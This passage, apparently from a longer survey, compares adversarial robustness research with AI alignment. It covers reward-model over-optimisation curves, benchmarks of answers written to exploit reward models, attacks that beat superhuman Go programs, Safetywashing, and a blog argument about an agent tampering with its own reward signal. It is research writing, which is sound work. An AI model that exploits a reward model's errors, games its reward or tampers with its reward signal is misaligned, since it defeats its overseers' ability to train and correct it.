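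They measured how far the optimised answers had moved from the original chatbot's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and defined d as its square root. The simplest way to optimise is "best-of-n", in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The gold score then follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

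where α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors take over. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Reinforcement learning gives a similar curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the best of about 150 answers has a d of 2 and a gold score of 1, which is the peak. The best of 60,000 answers has a higher reward model score but a gold score of only 0.66. If β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25, at about 1,400 answers.

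These values are invented, but Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data on 1,000 or fewer answers and then tested it on up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to answers unlike those the reward model had trained on. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, even though this is no longer true of very long ones. Random errors alone can't easily explain the fall, because if the reward model's prediction were the true quality plus ordinary noise, picking higher-scoring answers would still improve quality, though by less than expected. Gao and colleagues interpreted a lower β as greater robustness, and found that β fell smoothly as reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

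Larger reward models were therefore more robust, though they could still be over-optimised. Making the chatbot larger had little effect on where the score peaked, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. They warned that their chatbots weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the pattern might not hold for chatbots that were. Their gold model stood in for human judges, so the experiment leaves out cases in which people misjudge an answer.

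Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. Some methods train a chatbot directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of human feedback limits the gain. In their model, the average improvement in quality can't exceed

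σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of pairs that people have compared, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data reveal nothing about the rest. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original chatbot can't raise this limit, and it risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

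Because of the logarithm, extra feedback raises the limit only slightly. If p is 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises it by about 8%. The formula assumes that learning the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, which isn't true of real text. But when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, curves of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

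Adversarial training, the robustness field's own remedy, has also looked most useful for reward models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to find answers that fool a reward model, then adds them to that model's training data. Reward models trained this way were harder to exploit and produced better chatbots. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar results for chatbots with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Those trained with the more robust reward models moved less from their starting point, and a language model acting as judge preferred their answers. Human ratings would be stronger evidence, because a model judge may share some of a reward model's mistakes.

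Reward models remain easy to fool in many ways. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them on 13 kinds of exploitation, using 1,203 pairs of answers in which one answer was good and the other was written to exploit the reward model. It found severe failures on some kinds. Its proposed fix, which removes the features associated with exploitation from the last step of the scoring, did better than fine-tuning and requires no retraining. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) studies attacks that don't use meaningful language and calls them adversarial examples, the robustness field's term.

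### Superhuman but easy to beat

The best evidence that models won't become robust just by becoming more capable comes from the board game Go, in which programs have been far better than any human for years.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The best-known attack gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then captures the ring. The adversary won 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo and took less than 14% as much compute to train as KataGo, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. The attack could still win when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry it out by hand and beat several superhuman programs.

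In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues, most of them at FAR.AI, tested three ways of repairing the weakness. They expected Go to be an unusually easy case because the rules limit an attacker's moves and the program's whole purpose is to play well against an opponent. Even novices can learn to defend against the ring attack.

KataGo's developers had already tried the first repair, adding examples of the attack to the training games. The repaired program never lost to the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8% as much compute as the defence had used, and it then won 92% of games. Another adversary used a new attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, well above the 64 needed for superhuman play.

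The second repair was much closer to Mądry's version of adversarial training. Over nine rounds, the researchers trained an adversary to beat the program, then trained the program to beat the adversary. The final program usually beat the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's compute, still won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, using another version of the ring attack.

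Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which might have had different weaknesses, but it also lost to the ring attack. The researchers suspected that the problem comes from training mainly through self-play, where a program never meets an opponent that plays differently.

Adversarial training increased the resources attacks needed, especially when the Go program searched deeply, but the program didn't learn the general idea of a ring, which an amateur can grasp from a few examples. These results show that a system can perform excellently on average and still be beaten reliably with few resources. They don't show how likely an AI system in training is to exploit its overseer this way.

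### Which robustness scores rise with capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested more broadly whether safety scores improve just because models become more capable. If they do, a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test results that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

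Robustness scores rose with capability on static tests, which use a fixed set of difficult inputs, but not on dynamic tests, which create attacks against the particular model being tested. Ren and colleagues examined 63 adversarially trained image models and measured their capability by their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

This result supports continued work on robustness, because better models won't automatically have dynamic robustness. It also gives another reason to distrust the fixed lists of old jailbreaks that many designers used to test their defences. But Ren and colleagues pointed out that a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good. Their language models were also small by 2026 standards, so the pattern may have changed.

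Some tests that sound more like alignment did worse by this measure. MT-Bench, which scores how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that such tests mostly measure capability. Work on robustness to new attacks was therefore easier to distinguish from ordinary AI progress than some work called alignment.

### What robustness papers were about in August 2026

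The continuation of Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples contains 226 entries for August 2026. The table sorts them by the main subject of their titles.

| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Language models and agents built on them | 89 | 39% |
| Images and video | 42 | 19% |
| Other applications, such as malware, computer networks and speech | 40 | 18% |
| General methods and theory | 40 | 18% |
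| Models combining vision and language, including those that control robots | 15 | 7% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. One month is a small sample, and titles are a rough guide to what a paper covers. Some papers could go in more than one row. For instance, jailbreaks of image generators count as images here, and detectors of machine-written text count as other applications. Many of the 40 papers on general methods were probably tested on images. If all of them were, images would account for 82 papers, still slightly fewer than the number on language models.

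Language models had become a main subject of the field, but more than half of the papers that month were about something else, such as clothing that hides people from cameras, attacks on face recognition and ways to fool malware detectors. Few of these have an obvious use in alignment.

The language-model papers also seem to have been worded differently from the rest, since the list's classifier tended to give them lower scores. They made up five of the 40 papers that scored at least 90%, but 31 of the 55 that scored between the 40% cut-off and 50%. Many of them therefore barely met the classifier's threshold for robustness research, and a different cut-off would have changed their share of the list.

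Most of the language-model papers assume an outside attacker. Across the month, twelve titles mention jailbreaks and eleven mention prompt injection. None mentions reward models, reward hacking or deception. A few use the word "alignment", but usually to mean the training that makes a chatbot refuse harmful requests.

The classifier may partly explain this gap. It learned from papers about attacks, so it would probably miss an alignment paper that didn't use the vocabulary of attack and defence. The 2026 papers on fooling reward models show that such work exists, but the list can't establish how common it is.

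### Shared people and citations

Researchers in the two fields read each other's work and collaborate. Ziegler and colleagues presented the injury filter at NeurIPS, which also publishes image-robustness research. At least ten of the paper's 55 references have a co-author who received one of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants, among them Mądry, Kolter and Raghunathan.

Paul Christiano proposed the injury project. He had already worked with Nicholas Carlini, Ian Goodfellow and Catherine Olsson on a 2018 paper about adversarial examples without the usual limit on how much an image can be changed. Ziegler and colleagues cited that paper for their threat model. They took adversarial training from image research but dropped that limit.

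Gao and colleagues cited the 2013 discovery of adversarial examples and the 2019 guide to testing defences. They described adversarial robustness as "very closely related" to their subject, but didn't use any of the field's attacks or defences in their experiments. Ren's colleagues included Mazeika and Phan, who had also worked on *HarmBench*, the 2024 paper on adversarial training for chatbots.

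The August list includes a paper co-written by Chaowei Xiao, who received a robustness grant in 2022. It is about attackers who split a harmful request between accounts that a company can't connect. This is a practical problem for defences that rely on banning users, but it is still misuse.

These links show that ideas and people move between the fields. They don't show how often, because a handful of papers can't represent thousands.

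### One problem or two?

On one reading, robustness and alignment are the same problem in two settings. A model has learned something close to what people wanted, and a search finds where it differs. In one setting the search is an attack, and in the other it is the training of another model. Reward models fit this description well. Their failures come from optimisation, larger ones resist it better, and training on deliberately found failures helps.

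On the other reading, the fields mostly share a vocabulary. A researcher studying attacks on image classifiers knows the right label and can state what the attacker may change. With a deceptive model, nobody knows what triggers the deception or whether a trigger exists, and adversarial training can then hide the problem. Some remedies for over-optimisation, such as stopping training earlier or collecting new ratings as the chatbot changes, also draw little on robustness research.

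*The Hammer and the Nuke*, an essay on a personal blog, argues that only part of robustness research carries over. It considers an AI agent that can tamper with its own reward signal. Let R be the reward its designers intended, ν the amount added by tampering, and π the agent's way of choosing actions. Research on robustness to tampering by an outsider looks for

max over π of min over ν of (R + ν)

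while an agent that does its own tampering looks for

max over π of max over ν of (R + ν)

An agent can perform well under the worst tampering with its reward signal and still be strongly inclined to tamper with that signal in its own favour. The essay concludes that adversarial training won't solve this problem. It describes certified methods such as randomised smoothing as more promising, because they can guarantee that an agent acts the same way whatever happens to its reward signal.

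The first conclusion is convincing, but the second doesn't follow. Suppose a robot always walks to its reward counter and sets it to the maximum, whatever the counter shows. This robot tampers every time, but it would pass the test because its behaviour doesn't depend on the reward signal.
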